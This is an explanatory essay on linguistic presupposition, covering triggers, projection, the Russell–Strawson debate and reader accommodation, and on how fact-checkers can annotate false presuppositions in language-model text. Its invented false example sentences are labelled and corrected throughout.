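# False claims that language models presuppose rather than assert

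## What a presupposition is, and how one can be false

A presupposition is information that a sentence presents as taken for granted. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" asserts that China is not stockpiling metals now, but anyone who accepts the sentence also accepts that China used to stockpile them. Philosophers and linguists have argued about presuppositions since the late nineteenth century, mostly using short invented sentences. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write long explanatory texts that people consult for facts. These texts can pass on falsehoods through what they presuppose as well as what they assert, so anyone checking them, by hand or with software, has to check both.

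Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting and adds, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Her assertion, the main new claim, is that she has to run this errand. She presupposes that she has a sister. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses this example in *Common Ground* (2002) to explain how listeners take in presuppositions that are new to them. Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared. In the simplest case, it is what they all believe, all believe that they all believe, and so on. Alice speaks as if it were already common ground that she has a sister, but Bob may never have heard of her. Normally he will carry on after adding the presupposition to the common ground, a step called accommodation.

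A trigger is a word or construction that gives rise to a presupposition. "My sister" and the "stopped" in the sentence about China are both triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten classes of them and calls the list a small sample, so ordinary prose is full of triggers.

Presuppositions are distinguished by projection, which means they survive when the trigger sits under a negation, a question, a conditional or a word like "maybe". "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals", "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" and "If China has stopped stockpiling metals, prices will fall" all convey that China used to stockpile metals. None of them conveys that it has stopped. Presuppositions usually project, but there are exceptions. "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals, because it never started" is acceptable and doesn't presuppose that China used to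 stockpile metals. Similarly, "the knave" usually triggers the presupposition that there is a knave, but "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" doesn't presuppose this.

Entailment and implicature are related to presupposition but distinct from it. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true without the second being true: "The knave stole the tarts" entails that somebody stole something. An implicature is something a speaker suggests beyond what the words state or presuppose, and can take back without contradiction. A speaker who says "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left a few, but can add, "in fact, he stole them all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the three roughly as follows.

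| | Survives negation and questions? | Can the speaker deny it after a plain, unembedded sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entailment | No | No |
| Presupposition | Yes | No |
| Implicature | No | Yes |

A presupposition of a plain affirmative sentence is usually also an entailment. For example, if it is true that China has stopped stockpiling metals, then it must once have stockpiled them. Negating the sentence or turning it into a question removes ordinary entailments but leaves the presupposition in place.

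### The Curie passage

The following passage is an invention, not the output of any model. It packs the problem into three sentences.

> After Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, she directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris. She did not regret moving to the United States during the First World War. Her daughter Irène won a Nobel Prize too, in 1935.

Curie won two Nobel Prizes, for physics in 1903 and for chemistry in 1911. She directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute. She never moved to the United States, which she first visited in 1921. During the First World War she stayed in France and organised mobile X-ray units for the army. Irène Joliot-Curie shared the 1935 chemistry prize with her husband, Frédéric Joliot.

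| Sentence | Asserted | Presupposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curie directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris. **True** | Curie won a third Nobel Prize ("after", "her third Nobel Prize"). **False** |
| 2 | Curie had no regrets about the move. **No move to have regrets about** | Curie moved to the United States during the First World War ("regret"). **False** |
| 3 | Irène won a Nobel Prize in 1935. **True** | Curie had a daughter Irène ("her daughter"). **True**. Somebody else relevant won a Nobel Prize ("too"). **True** |

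The middle sentence already contains a "not", but it still presupposes the move to America. Stalnaker's similar example, "Sam does not regret voting for Nader", presupposes that Sam voted for Nader. The Irène sentence is a control. It has triggers like the others, but all its presuppositions are true, so a method that flags it is treating a trigger as an error.

The table marks each piece separately but leaves open what to call a whole sentence whose presupposition is false. Philosophers have disagreed about that for more than a century.

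### The king of France

Most of the argument has been about one sentence, "The king of France is bald", uttered at a time when France has no king.

Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, took the king's existence to be part of what a speaker says with the sentence. On his analysis the speaker makes three claims at once: somebody is king of France, nobody else is, and that person is bald. In modern notation, with K for "is king of France" and B for "is bald":

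∃x [ K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x) ]

A conjunction with a false part is false, so the sentence is, in Russell's words, "plainly false". If so, its negation, "The king of France is not bald", ought to be true. But the king would not appear on a list of everything that is bald or on a list of everything that is not. Russell's solution was to distinguish two readings of the negation. If "not" applies only to the baldness, the speaker claims that France has a king with hair, which is false. If it applies to the whole conjunction, the speaker only denies that France has a bald king, and that denial is true.

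P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that a person who uses the sentence is not telling anyone that France has a king. The speaker first tries to pick somebody out and then to describe him. If the first step fails, the speaker has not described anyone, truly or falsely. According to Cohen's lecture notes *Strawson* (2008), the dispute comes down to whether the sentence is false when there is no king, as Russell held, or neither true nor false, as Strawson held. Cohen thinks this is the weak point of Strawson's view, since Strawson needs to explain why a meaningful sentence sometimes has no truth value.

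Strawson did not always hold that a false presupposition leaves a statement neither true nor false. Stephen Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* collects his exceptions. In one, a man selling something tells a buyer that the lodger next door has offered twice the price, but there is no lodger. The buyer may fairly answer "That's false". In another, someone says that the United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties. No body has that title, but it is clear which one the speaker means, and Strawson was inclined to accept the remark as true. So a statement with a false presupposition can be judged false, neither true nor false, or true, and Strawson gave an example of each.

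*Presuppositions* (Stalnaker, 1973) argues that presupposing is primarily something people do. Roughly, a speaker presupposes that P if the speaker is disposed to talk as if P were taken for granted, and as if the audience recognised this. A sentence presupposes P only in a derivative sense, when using it would normally be inappropriate unless the speaker presupposed P. Whether a presupposition is present then no longer depends on what happens to the sentence's truth value when the presupposition is false. For example, in "Even George Lakoff might be the Democratic nominee", the word "even" adds the presupposition that Lakoff's nomination would be unexpected. Stalnaker sees no reason why the rest of the sentence couldn't be true if that presupposition were false. He also doubts that anyone has clear intuitions about the truth value of statements with false presuppositions, so he does not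 base his argument on them.

His definition is about how a speaker talks, so a speaker can presuppose P without believing it. This makes the definition easier to apply to text from a language model, because we can ask what a reader must take for granted to make sense of the text without settling whether the model believes anything.

Philosophers used to rely on their own judgements of such sentences, but experimenters have since asked ordinary speakers. In *Experimenting with the king of France*, Abrusán and Szendrői (2013) gave 33 native speakers of English what looked like a trivia quiz, with the answers "true", "false" and "can't say". The 88 test sentences put eight empty descriptions ("the emperor of Canada", "the volcanoes of Kent") in eleven kinds of sentence, and were mixed with twice as many ordinary true and false statements. Only for negative sentences did judgements vary with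 what the sentence was about and whether people had some independent way to check it. In a later manuscript, *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, Thalmann (2025) found that people judged a sentence much as they judged plain falsehoods when its "the" phrase fitted nothing. When the phrase fitted more than one thing, their answers matched neither the true nor the false control sentences.

On this evidence, Russell's verdict on simple affirmative sentences is closer to popular judgement than Strawson's. But the experiments tested phrases with "the", and the British quiz-takers could be expected to know that Canada has no emperor. The Curie passage relies on "after" and "regret", and many readers could not say offhand how many Nobel Prizes she won, so we can't assume they would answer "false".

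There is even some reason to expect otherwise. The linguist Kai von Fintel proposed a test for when people reject a sentence with a false presupposition as false. The intuitive idea, as Holton (2005) puts it in course notes, is that they do so if they would still judge the sentence false after coming to believe the presupposition. A reader who came to believe that Curie won the third prize would find nothing else wrong with the first Curie sentence. By von Fintel's test, then, an informed reader has no independent ground for calling it false, and may feel only that something is off.

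### What a checker should write down

A checker has to choose one of three policies, which correspond to the three verdicts. The checker can count the sentence as false, count it as neither true nor false, or judge the assertion alone and record the false presupposition as a separate error.

Counting the whole sentence as false is simple and catches the false claim about a third Nobel Prize, but it also rejects the detail about the laboratory, which was real. It is unreliable for negated sentences, too. If we extend Russell's treatment of "the" to "regret", the second Curie sentence contains a "not" and two claims, that she emigrated and that she regretted it. If the "not" applies to both claims together, the sentence is true because she never emigrated. A checker who reads it that way will pass the sentence, even though a trusting reader would conclude from it that she emigrated.

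A verdict of "neither true nor false" avoids that problem, because the presupposition is false with or without the "not". But a tally with columns only for true and false has no place for this verdict. If the checker drops such sentences from the count, the error goes uncounted. If the checker adds a third column, the Curie sentences may be grouped with opinions and predictions, which lack a clear truth value for different reasons.

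Recording the asserted claim and the presupposed claim separately keeps the most information. The claim about the laboratory is marked true and the third prize is marked as a presupposed error, so whoever corrects the text knows which word to change. Yablo's principled reason for separating the two is that speakers generally vouch for what they assert but not for what they presuppose. In his example, astronomers who say that the number of planets is nine are not giving a professional opinion on whether numbers exist.

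A reader can still come away believing in the third prize even if the writer never vouched for it, so that argument doesn't excuse the text. Stalnaker pointed out that people sometimes make a remark mainly to communicate its presupposition. Someone asks of his baby daughter, "How old is he?", and he answers, "She is ten months old," which tells the person that the baby is a girl. Similarly, "her third Nobel Prize" may well be the first mention a biography's reader has seen of how many she won.

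The separate-entry policy works less well for the second false Curie sentence than for the first. In the first, as in the Chamber of Deputies example, the label is wrong but a nearby correct one exists. Changing "third" to "second" corrects the sentence without affecting the assertion. The second is more like the example of the lodger next door. There was no wartime move to substitute for the one described, so "she did not regret it" isn't about anything. The sensible entry is one presupposed error with no verdict on the assertion, because credit for a true assertion would be unwarranted and marking a second error would count one mistake twice.

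### Presupposed errors, asserted errors and misleading implicatures

A presupposed error is a false claim that a text presupposes rather than asserts. A text can also convey the same falsehood about Curie in other ways, and each needs a different correction.

"Marie Curie moved to the United States during the First World War" asserts something false, so its negation is true. Negating the sentence in the passage doesn't correct the error, because "She regretted moving to the United States" and "She did not regret moving to the United States" both falsely presuppose that she moved there. A reader who objects to either sentence has to say that she never moved there.

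The sentence "Marie Curie lived in France for some of the First World War" contains no false assertion or presupposition, because she lived there for all of the war. But a reader will probably infer that she spent the rest of it elsewhere. The writer could have added "in fact, for all of it" without contradiction, so this inference is a misleading implicature. A checker who looks only for false claims will miss the problem, because the sentence is misleading rather than false.

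A sentence can also have a true presupposition and a false assertion, the reverse of the opening Curie example. "After Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, she directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Chicago" correctly presupposes that she won a second Nobel Prize but wrongly asserts that the laboratory was in Chicago.

Whether an error is asserted or presupposed also depends on the surrounding text. Stalnaker observed that once someone has asserted something, the speaker may reasonably presuppose it until someone challenges, retracts or forgets it. If the passage had opened with "Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes", the later phrase "her third Nobel Prize" would only have repeated an asserted error, and a checker could have caught it in the opening sentence. But no sentence in the actual passage asserts that she won three, and the false number appears only inside the "after"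 clause.

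## Finding the presuppositions in a passage

An annotator can find errors like Curie's third Nobel Prize in four steps: underline every trigger in the passage, write out each presupposition as a full sentence, check that it really is a presupposition, and record how firmly the text conveys it. Fact-checking comes afterwards, because someone who checks facts along the way tends to write down only the presuppositions that look wrong, which makes it impossible to calculate what share of all the presuppositions were false.

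A written-out presupposition should make sense on its own, use names instead of pronouns, and claim no more than the trigger supports. For example, "After Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize" becomes "Marie Curie won at least three Nobel Prizes". "Exactly three" would be too strong, because the clause doesn't rule out a fourth.

### The triggers

The sentences in this table are inventions. Each has a common kind of trigger and a false presupposition.

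| Trigger | Sentence | False presupposition | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | The moon of Venus is too faint to see without a telescope. | Venus has a moon. | It has none. |
| Possessive | Isaac Newton's wife burned many of his letters. | Newton had a wife. | He never married. |
| Temporal clause | After Robert Falcon Scott became the first person to reach the South Pole, he died on the return journey. | Scott reached the Pole first. | Roald Amundsen beat him by about five weeks. |
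| Change-of-state verb | Norway left the European Union in 1994. | Norway had been a member. | Its voters rejected joining that year. |
| "Again" | Argentina won the men's football World Cup again in 1978. | Argentina had won it before. | This was its first win. |
| "Still" | Kyoto was still Japan's capital in 794. | Kyoto was the capital before 794. | It became the capital that year. |
| "Too" | Of the three planets nearest the Sun, Earth has a moon too. | Mercury or Venus has a moon. | Neither does. |
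| Factive verb | Few people realise that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. | Astronauts can see it from there. | They can't. |
| Cleft | It was David Hilbert who won the first Nobel Prize in mathematics. | Somebody won such a prize. | There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. |
| Counterfactual | If Shakespeare had written sonnets, more people would read his poetry. | Shakespeare wrote no sonnets. | He wrote more than 150. |
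| Event noun | The fall of Constantinople to the Mongols in 1453 ended the Byzantine Empire. | Constantinople fell to the Mongols. | It fell to the Ottomans. |

A phrase with "the" usually presupposes that exactly one thing fits it. "The moon of Mars" is therefore wrong too, because Mars has two.

With "after", "when" and "while", the annotator can usually copy the clause out as it stands. "Before" needs more care, because "Mozart died before he finished his Requiem" doesn't presuppose that he finished it, and he didn't.

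"Again", "still" and "too" point back to something, so the annotator should look for it in the preceding sentences. "Too" is especially hard to accept when there is nothing for it to point back to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Wilma is pregnant, too" would be very peculiar if nobody else who might be pregnant was under discussion.

In a cleft, the highlighted name belongs to the assertion. Replacing "David Hilbert" with "somebody" gives the presupposition.

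Claims in phrases built on event nouns, such as "the rise of", "the collapse of" and "her refusal to", are easy to miss because no verb states them. It helps to turn the noun back into a verb, so that "the fall of Constantinople to the Mongols in 1453" becomes "Constantinople fell to the Mongols in 1453". One such phrase can contain several claims. Constantinople did fall in 1453, so only the claim about who took it should count as an error.

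Counterfactuals are the least reliable triggers in the table. The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson pointed out that a doctor can say "If Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" to argue that Jones did take arsenic. The simple past ("if Shakespeare wrote sonnets today") differs from this form, and Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2026) see no reason to expect in advance that one analysis will cover both. The annotator should mark a counterfactual's presupposition as weak unless the passage makes clear that the writer takes the "if" clause to be false.

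The table is not complete. Adverbs of manner are also triggers, since "Lincoln did not resign willingly" conveys that he resigned. Some constructions look like triggers but aren't. "Sydney, which is Australia's capital, hosted the 2000 Olympics" contains a false side remark that survives when the sentence becomes a question, but such remarks usually offer the reader new information rather than treating it as already known. They belong with the assertions, and a checker still has to check them.

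### Testing a candidate

Take "Norway left the European Union in 1994". The annotator has written down "Norway was once a member of the European Union" and now rewrites the original in four ways:

- Norway did not leave the European Union in 1994.
- Did Norway leave the European Union in 1994?
- If Norway left the European Union in 1994, its fishing fleet gained.
- Perhaps Norway left the European Union in 1994.

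Each version still suggests that Norway was a member, and none commits the writer to its having left.

The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends trying a range of rewritings, because negation alone is not enough. In its example "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too", it is unclear whether the "not" applies to "too", so the test result is hard to interpret. Some inferences also survive negation but few other rewritings. In another of its examples, "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't.

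*Presupposition projection as a scope phenomenon* (Grove, 2021) lists this family of rewritten sentences alongside a second test, which von Fintel proposed in 2004. The annotator imagines a reader interrupting with "Hey, wait a minute". The reply "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea Norway was ever in the European Union" sounds natural, but "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea Norway left" sounds odd, because the point of the sentence was to tell the reader that. This test works on the sentence as written, which helps when the rewritten versions are clumsy. But the reply also suits the side remark about Sydney, so the test separates the main claim from everything else without showing that the rest is presupposed.

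I suggest grading each presupposition as *firm* or *weak*. It is firm if it survives all four rewritings and the writer could not deny it straight after the original sentence. It is weak if it survives only some of the rewritings, or if the context could easily remove it.

### Tense

Tense is easy to miss because there is no separate word to underline. A present-tense sentence can become false over time, so the annotator needs a reference date. For a chatbot's answer, that is the day the model wrote it.

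"Angela Merkel is Chancellor of Germany" asserts something false, because she left office in December 2021. "Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, has a doctorate in quantum chemistry" asserts something true but presupposes that she is still in office. The question "Does Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, have a doctorate in quantum chemistry?" presupposes the same thing. With a past-tense verb, the title can also refer to the past, so "Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, visited Athens in 2012" is fine.

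Institutions work the same way. "The League of Nations has its headquarters in Geneva" asserts a location and presupposes that the League exists, although it dissolved itself in 1946. "The League of Nations doesn't have its headquarters in Paris" also presupposes that the League exists. Some present-tense statements don't presuppose that their subject exists now. "Shakespeare is famous" doesn't suggest that he is alive, and neither does "1903: Curie wins her first Nobel Prize" in a timeline suggest that she is, so neither statement needs an entry.

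The present perfect ("has won", "has visited") suggests that its subject is alive. The number in "Marie Curie has won two Nobel Prizes" is correct, but the sentence sounds wrong because she died in 1934. Linguists call this a lifetime effect. Palleschi, Ronderos and Knoeferle (2025), in *Living in the present*, explain that the English perfect describes an event within a period that extends to the present, and that the subject has to exist at the time the tense refers to. The similar-looking German form behaves more like the English simple past, so a careless translation from German could wrongly imply that a dead person is alive.

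Palleschi and colleagues tested whether readers notice when the present perfect is used about a dead person. Participants read that a celebrity was alive ("Beyoncé is an American performer. She lives in California.") or dead (Whitney Houston, who "died in California"), and then a sentence such as "She has performed in many arenas". In the first experiment, with 22 readers in the analysis, the perfect sounded less natural when the celebrity was dead. The odds of a higher rating fell to roughly a third, compared with less than a thousandth for "will perform", so the perfect sounded much less unnatural than the future. In two larger online experiments, with 138 and 146 readers, people took about 0.5 and 0.8 seconds longer over the perfect when the celebrity was dead. Because all these readers had just learned whether the celebrity was alive, the results show that they noticed a clash, but not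 that a reader who didn't know would conclude that Houston was alive.

The simple past can mislead in the opposite direction. "Will Smith was from West Philadelphia" suggests that he is dead. Altshuler and Schwarzschild derive this suggestion as an implicature in *Moment of Change, Cessation Implicatures and Simultaneous Readings*. They assume that a state which holds at one moment also holds at some earlier moment and some later one. If Ann is mayor now, she was also mayor at some earlier moment, so "Ann is mayor" entails "Ann was mayor". The past-tense sentence is therefore weaker, and choosing it suggests that the stronger one is false and Ann is no longer mayor, just as "most" suggests "not all". They note that if somebody "was Dutch", and being Dutch is for life, we conclude that he has died.

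It is less settled whether the perfect presupposes that its subject exists. If that requirement is part of what the tense means, it looks like a presupposition. Alternatively, the suggestion may come from competition between tenses. The simple past is the default, so a reader who meets the perfect works out why the writer didn't use the simple past. Palleschi and colleagues point out that this would explain a pattern in which misusing the perfect slows readers but misusing the simple past doesn't. In their third experiment, both slowed readers. The delay was about 0.4 seconds when a simple-past sentence followed a mention of a living celebrity, roughly half the delay for the perfect after a dead one. This doesn't settle the matter, because a simple-past sentence with no date is also odd in leaving open which past time the writer means.

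For annotation, the tests matter more than the theory. "Ann was mayor in 2020, and she still is" sounds fine, so the suggestion that she is no longer mayor is an implicature and belongs on a separate list of misleading statements. "Has Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes?" still suggests that she is alive, and "Marie Curie has won two Nobel Prizes, but she died in 1934" sounds odd, so the suggestion made by the present perfect behaves like a presupposition. It should still get the grade "weak", because it weakens when the sentence is about something that still exists. In a pair of examples that goes back to Noam Chomsky, "Einstein has visited Princeton" sounds wrong, but "Princeton has been visited by Einstein" sounds much better.

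### Reports, beliefs and conditionals

A trigger inside a longer sentence may lose its presupposition. In 1973 the linguist Lauri Karttunen sorted the surrounding constructions into three types: plugs, which block presuppositions, holes, which let them through, and filters, which let only some through. "Perhaps" is a hole, while "told" is a plug, so "Mary told Jim that the king of France was bald" doesn't commit the writer to the claim that France has a king.

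Verbs of belief are harder to classify. "Percival Lowell believed that the canals of Mars carried water" conveys that Lowell believed in the canals, which is true, and may also convey that Mars has canals, which is false. The annotator should write down both and mark the claim about Mars as weak.

"If", "and" and "or" are filters, which means that they pass on only some of the presuppositions of the clauses they join. "If A, then B" presupposes whatever A presupposes. It also presupposes whatever B does, unless A and background knowledge together entail it. The rule for "A or B" is the same, except that the negation of A replaces A in the last condition. In Karttunen's example, a speaker says that Geraldine either isn't a Mormon or "has given up wearing her holy underwear". Given the background belief that all Mormons wear such underwear, the sentence doesn't presuppose that Geraldine ever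 did.

Using a later version of Karttunen's theory, the annotator can insert the presupposition just before the clause that contains the trigger and see whether it adds anything. In "If Newton married, then *he had a wife and* his wife left no letters", the words in italics are redundant, so the annotator has nothing to record. In "If Newton lived in Cambridge, then *he had a wife and* his wife left no letters", they add a false claim.

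Researchers disagree about exactly what to write in the second case. Where p is the presupposition of B, the later theory predicts that "If A, then B" presupposes only the conditional A → p. That works when A entails p, since A → p is then trivially true, but it often seems too weak. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", which the theory predicts presupposes only "If Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife". People normally conclude that Theo has a wife, whatever he thinks of sonnets. This mismatch is called the proviso problem.

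One explanation is plausibility, though it can't account for every case. Hating sonnets has no bearing on whether someone has a wife, so the reader assumes that the writer takes the wife for granted. In "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wet suit", being a diver does explain having a wet suit, so the conditional reading is natural. Plausibility doesn't explain the contrast that the Stanford Encyclopedia draws between "Peter knows that if the problem was easy, someone solved it" and "If the problem was easy, then it was Kristie who solved it". The theory assigns both the presupposition that if the problem was easy, someone solved it, but only the sentence about Kristie suggests outright that someone did.

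*Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing language models, built around five relations between the "if" clause and the presupposition. Its examples are also a useful guide for annotators. The last column is a recommendation based on the reasoning above.

| The "if" clause... | Example | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| states the presupposition | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party. | Nothing |
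| entails it | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald. | Nothing |
| follows from it | If John has children, he'll bring his four-year-old daughter to the party. | If John has children, he has a four-year-old daughter. |
| makes it likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | If John is a scuba diver, he has a wetsuit. |
| has no bearing on it | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport. | John has a sister. |

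The last two rows are less certain than they look. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, had 120 native English speakers read 90 conditionals and rate from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposition was to be true. An irrelevant "if" clause lowered the ratings substantially, though they should have been high if readers simply took John's sister for granted. The ratings then depended on how common the thing was in general, so people doubted a Rolex more than a smartphone. A likelihood rating doesn't directly measure what a sentence presupposes, and some of the irrelevant pairings, such as liking coffee and owning a wetsuit, make strange sentences. Still, the result is a reason to mark "John has a sister" as weak.

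Annotators will also disagree about the scuba diver example. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the presupposition as only conditional, but in the 2026 dataset built around the example of Theo's wife, the human label is that John does have a wetsuit. If the choice affects whether the text contains an error, the annotator should write down both versions and note which one is false.

### Focus

Strawson noticed that "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" seems plainly false, whereas "The king of France is bald" had seemed to him neither true nor false. He explained that the first sentence is about the exhibition, and the king is part of the new information about it. Because France has no king, that information is false. Linguists call the part of a sentence that carries the new information the focus.

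Some linguists conclude that focus suspends the presupposition, but von Fintel thinks "the king of France" always presupposes that France has a king, and that focus changes only how we judge the sentence. The evidence for the contrast itself is mixed. Abrusán and Szendrői found such an effect only in negative sentences, and both of Strawson's examples are affirmative.

Not every trigger can carry the focus. In *Presupposition: Accepted Information or Embraced Beliefs?*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) identify two kinds that can, "the" phrases and temporal clauses, and use both to study which presuppositions mislead listeners. In speech, stress shows where the focus is. If a lecturer says, "If the T.A. discovers that your work is plagiarised, I will be forced to notify the Dean," with the stress on "discovers", the lecturer seems to know about the plagiarism already, whereas stress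 on "plagiarised" leaves open whether there was any.

Written text has no audible stress, so the annotator has to ask which question the sentence answers. "Curie directed a laboratory after she won her third Nobel Prize" could answer "What did Curie do?" or "When did Curie direct a laboratory?" If it answers the second question, the false prize is part of the new information. The annotator should keep the entry in either case, since the text conveys the falsehood on both Strawson's view and von Fintel's, and add a note that it may count as asserted, but must not put the entry on both lists.

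### Verbs that presuppose more or less firmly

Factive verbs such as "know", "realise" and "discover" do not always presuppose the clause that follows them, though they are supposed to. "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" presupposes that Luke was alive. But a general who said in 2008 "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive" did not presuppose that Omar was alive, because if that were already common ground, the general would have known it.

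The linguist Dorit Abusch proposed dividing presupposition triggers into soft ones, whose presuppositions are easily cancelled, and hard ones. "Win" is a soft trigger because someone can say "I have no idea whether John ran in the race, but if he won it, he has a record number of victories" without presupposing that he ran. Clefts, such as "it was John who read it", are hard triggers, so "I have no idea whether anyone read the letter, but if it was John who read it, he should keep quiet" sounds wrong. Later experiments have cast doubt on the division. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one study in which context mattered more than the class of trigger, and another that found no difference in processing time between the two classes.

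In *Preconditions and Projection*, Roberts and Simons (2023) go further and argue that factive and change-of-state verbs have no presuppositions written into their meanings. On their account, the inferences survive embedding because of the verbs' detailed meanings and how people reason about conversation. For instance, only someone who has started can stop. If they are right, we should expect the inferences to vary from one context to the next.

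In *Are There Factive Predicates?* (2022), Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser ran six experiments on twenty English verbs and similar expressions that take a "that" clause, including "know", "discover", "confess", "confirm" and "think". They found little support for a sharp line between factive and non-factive verbs. People took the "that" clause to be true to varying degrees, which differed a good deal even among the verbs that linguists call factive.

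An annotator should write down the "that" clause after any verb that might presuppose it, rather than work from a fixed list of factive verbs, and then check whether the clause still seems true when the sentence is turned into a question. "Did the public know that the drug was unsafe?" strongly suggests that it was unsafe, so the annotator marks the entry as firm. The entry is weak for "Did the inquiry confirm that the drug was unsafe?", which leaves the matter more open. Whatever the grade, anyone checking the plain statement "The inquiry confirmed that the drug was unsafe" has to verify both that the drug was unsafe and that the inquiry found this.

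## How readers take in what is presupposed

After finding a presupposed error, a checker has to decide how heavily to weigh it against the same falsehood stated outright. That depends on how readers respond, because a falsehood they notice and discard does little harm, but one they miss may do more harm than a false assertion they would have questioned.

### Why listeners go along

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard rule for accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If someone makes a remark that is acceptable only if the parties presuppose P, and they weren't already presupposing it, then P becomes one of their presuppositions at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. For example, when a speaker says "my sister" to people who have never heard of her, the listeners usually begin to presuppose that the speaker has a sister. Lewis contrasted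 this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls, but setting off after three doesn't create the fourth.

Lewis's rule describes what listeners do but not why they cooperate. Stalnaker explains why without a special rule. When Alice mentions her sister, Bob can tell that she is treating the sister's existence as shared information. He has no reason to think she is mistaken about her own family, so he comes to believe that she has a sister, and both of them can tell that he will. The sister's existence is then common ground by the time he considers whether Alice really has to go to the airport, and it doesn't need to be common ground any earlier.

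According to Kai von Fintel, a presupposition that is new to the listener should be something that "the hearer will not want to dispute". In one of his examples, a speaker apologises for being late and explains that he had to take his daughter to the doctor. Listeners who didn't know he had a daughter are unlikely to interrupt to ask. In another example, a woman mentions to her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. Her father, who didn't know she had a fiancé, will interrupt. Having a fiancé is no less plausible than having a daughter, but the news matters too much to him for her to mention it only in passing.

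Implausible content also falls outside Lewis's "certain limits". A reader who knows roughly who Curie was would not accept "after she won her third Olympic medal", but would more readily accept "after she won her third Nobel Prize", because she did win two.

Some triggers also restrict what readers can accommodate. "Too" has to refer back to something, and Saul Kripke pointed out that general knowledge can't supply it. "Sam is having dinner in New York tonight, too" sounds odd with no earlier context, even though everyone knows that millions of other people are having dinner there. But later experiments in German and French found that people can accommodate "too" in a coherent text.

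A reader can go along with a presupposition without believing it. Stalnaker defines accepting something as treating it as true for some purpose, and he holds that common ground requires only acceptance. In his example, someone mistakes a man's baby daughter for a boy and asks his age. The father could have answered just "ten months" and not corrected the mistake. He would then have accepted during the exchange that the child was a boy, without believing it. A reader can likewise accept the number in "her third Nobel Prize" in order to read on about the laboratory. Only experiments can show whether she later remembers the number as a fact.

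Refusing a presupposition can also make a remark less relevant to the listener. Mazzarella and Domaneschi (2018), in *Presuppositional effects and ostensive-inferential communication*, start from the linguist Mandy Simons's idea that a remark's presuppositions are what the listener has to accept for the remark to be relevant in the way the speaker intended. For example, someone asks how things are between Smith and Olivia and is told, "They went out again." The answer presupposes an earlier date. The listener needs that date to conclude that a romance may be developing, and without it the answer loses most of its point.

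Mazzarella and Domaneschi also discuss Marina Sbisà's doubt that speakers' uses of presupposition divide neatly into reminders and news. A speaker may be unsure what the audience knows, the audience may have forgotten it, or only half the audience may know it. Published text nearly always has a mixed audience. The phrase "her third Nobel Prize" contradicts what some readers know and is news to others, so the two groups need separate experiments. An experimenter can measure whether knowledgeable readers notice the error, but the others don't know enough to notice it, so the experimenter can measure only whether they believe it.

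### Older experiments and their faults

Most of the early work tested whether people notice false presuppositions. In 1974 Hornby gave people a sentence such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle" and then showed them a picture for a fraction of a second. Some pictures contradicted the presupposition that somebody is riding the bicycle, for example by showing a girl on a scooter. Others contradicted the assertion that the rider is the girl, for example by showing a boy on a bicycle. People missed the mismatch more often when the picture contradicted the presupposition. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) object that linguists disagree about whether clefts like this trigger presuppositions or merely mark which part of the sentence is the focus. On the second view, Hornby showed only that people check the focus more carefully than the rest.

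Research on the Moses illusion has a similar problem. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people "How many animals of each type did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although a later question confirmed that they knew Noah sailed the Ark. They had read each question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. But Erickson and Mattson did not compare presupposing the error with asserting it. Brédart and Modolo came closer to that comparison in 1988. Their participants noticed the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". Both sentences are clefts, though, so the objection to Hornby applies here too.

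The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. People who know the right name overlook a wrong one only when the two are close in meaning. Language models often make mistakes of this kind, giving the wrong year, prize or colleague in an otherwise sensible sentence.

Loftus also studied how presuppositions affect memory. In 1975 she showed people a short film with no school bus in it, then asked half of them "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" and the other half "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A week later she asked everyone the second question, and more of those first asked about the children wrongly said they had seen a bus. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues find two faults in the comparison. The question about the children draws attention away from the bus, whether or not it presupposes anything. The other group also heard the same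 question twice, which may have helped them answer consistently. An experiment by Loftus and Zanni from the same year avoids the first fault because its questions about a filmed car accident differed by only one word. People were more likely to say they had seen a broken headlight that wasn't in the film when asked about "the broken headlight" than when asked about "a broken headlight".

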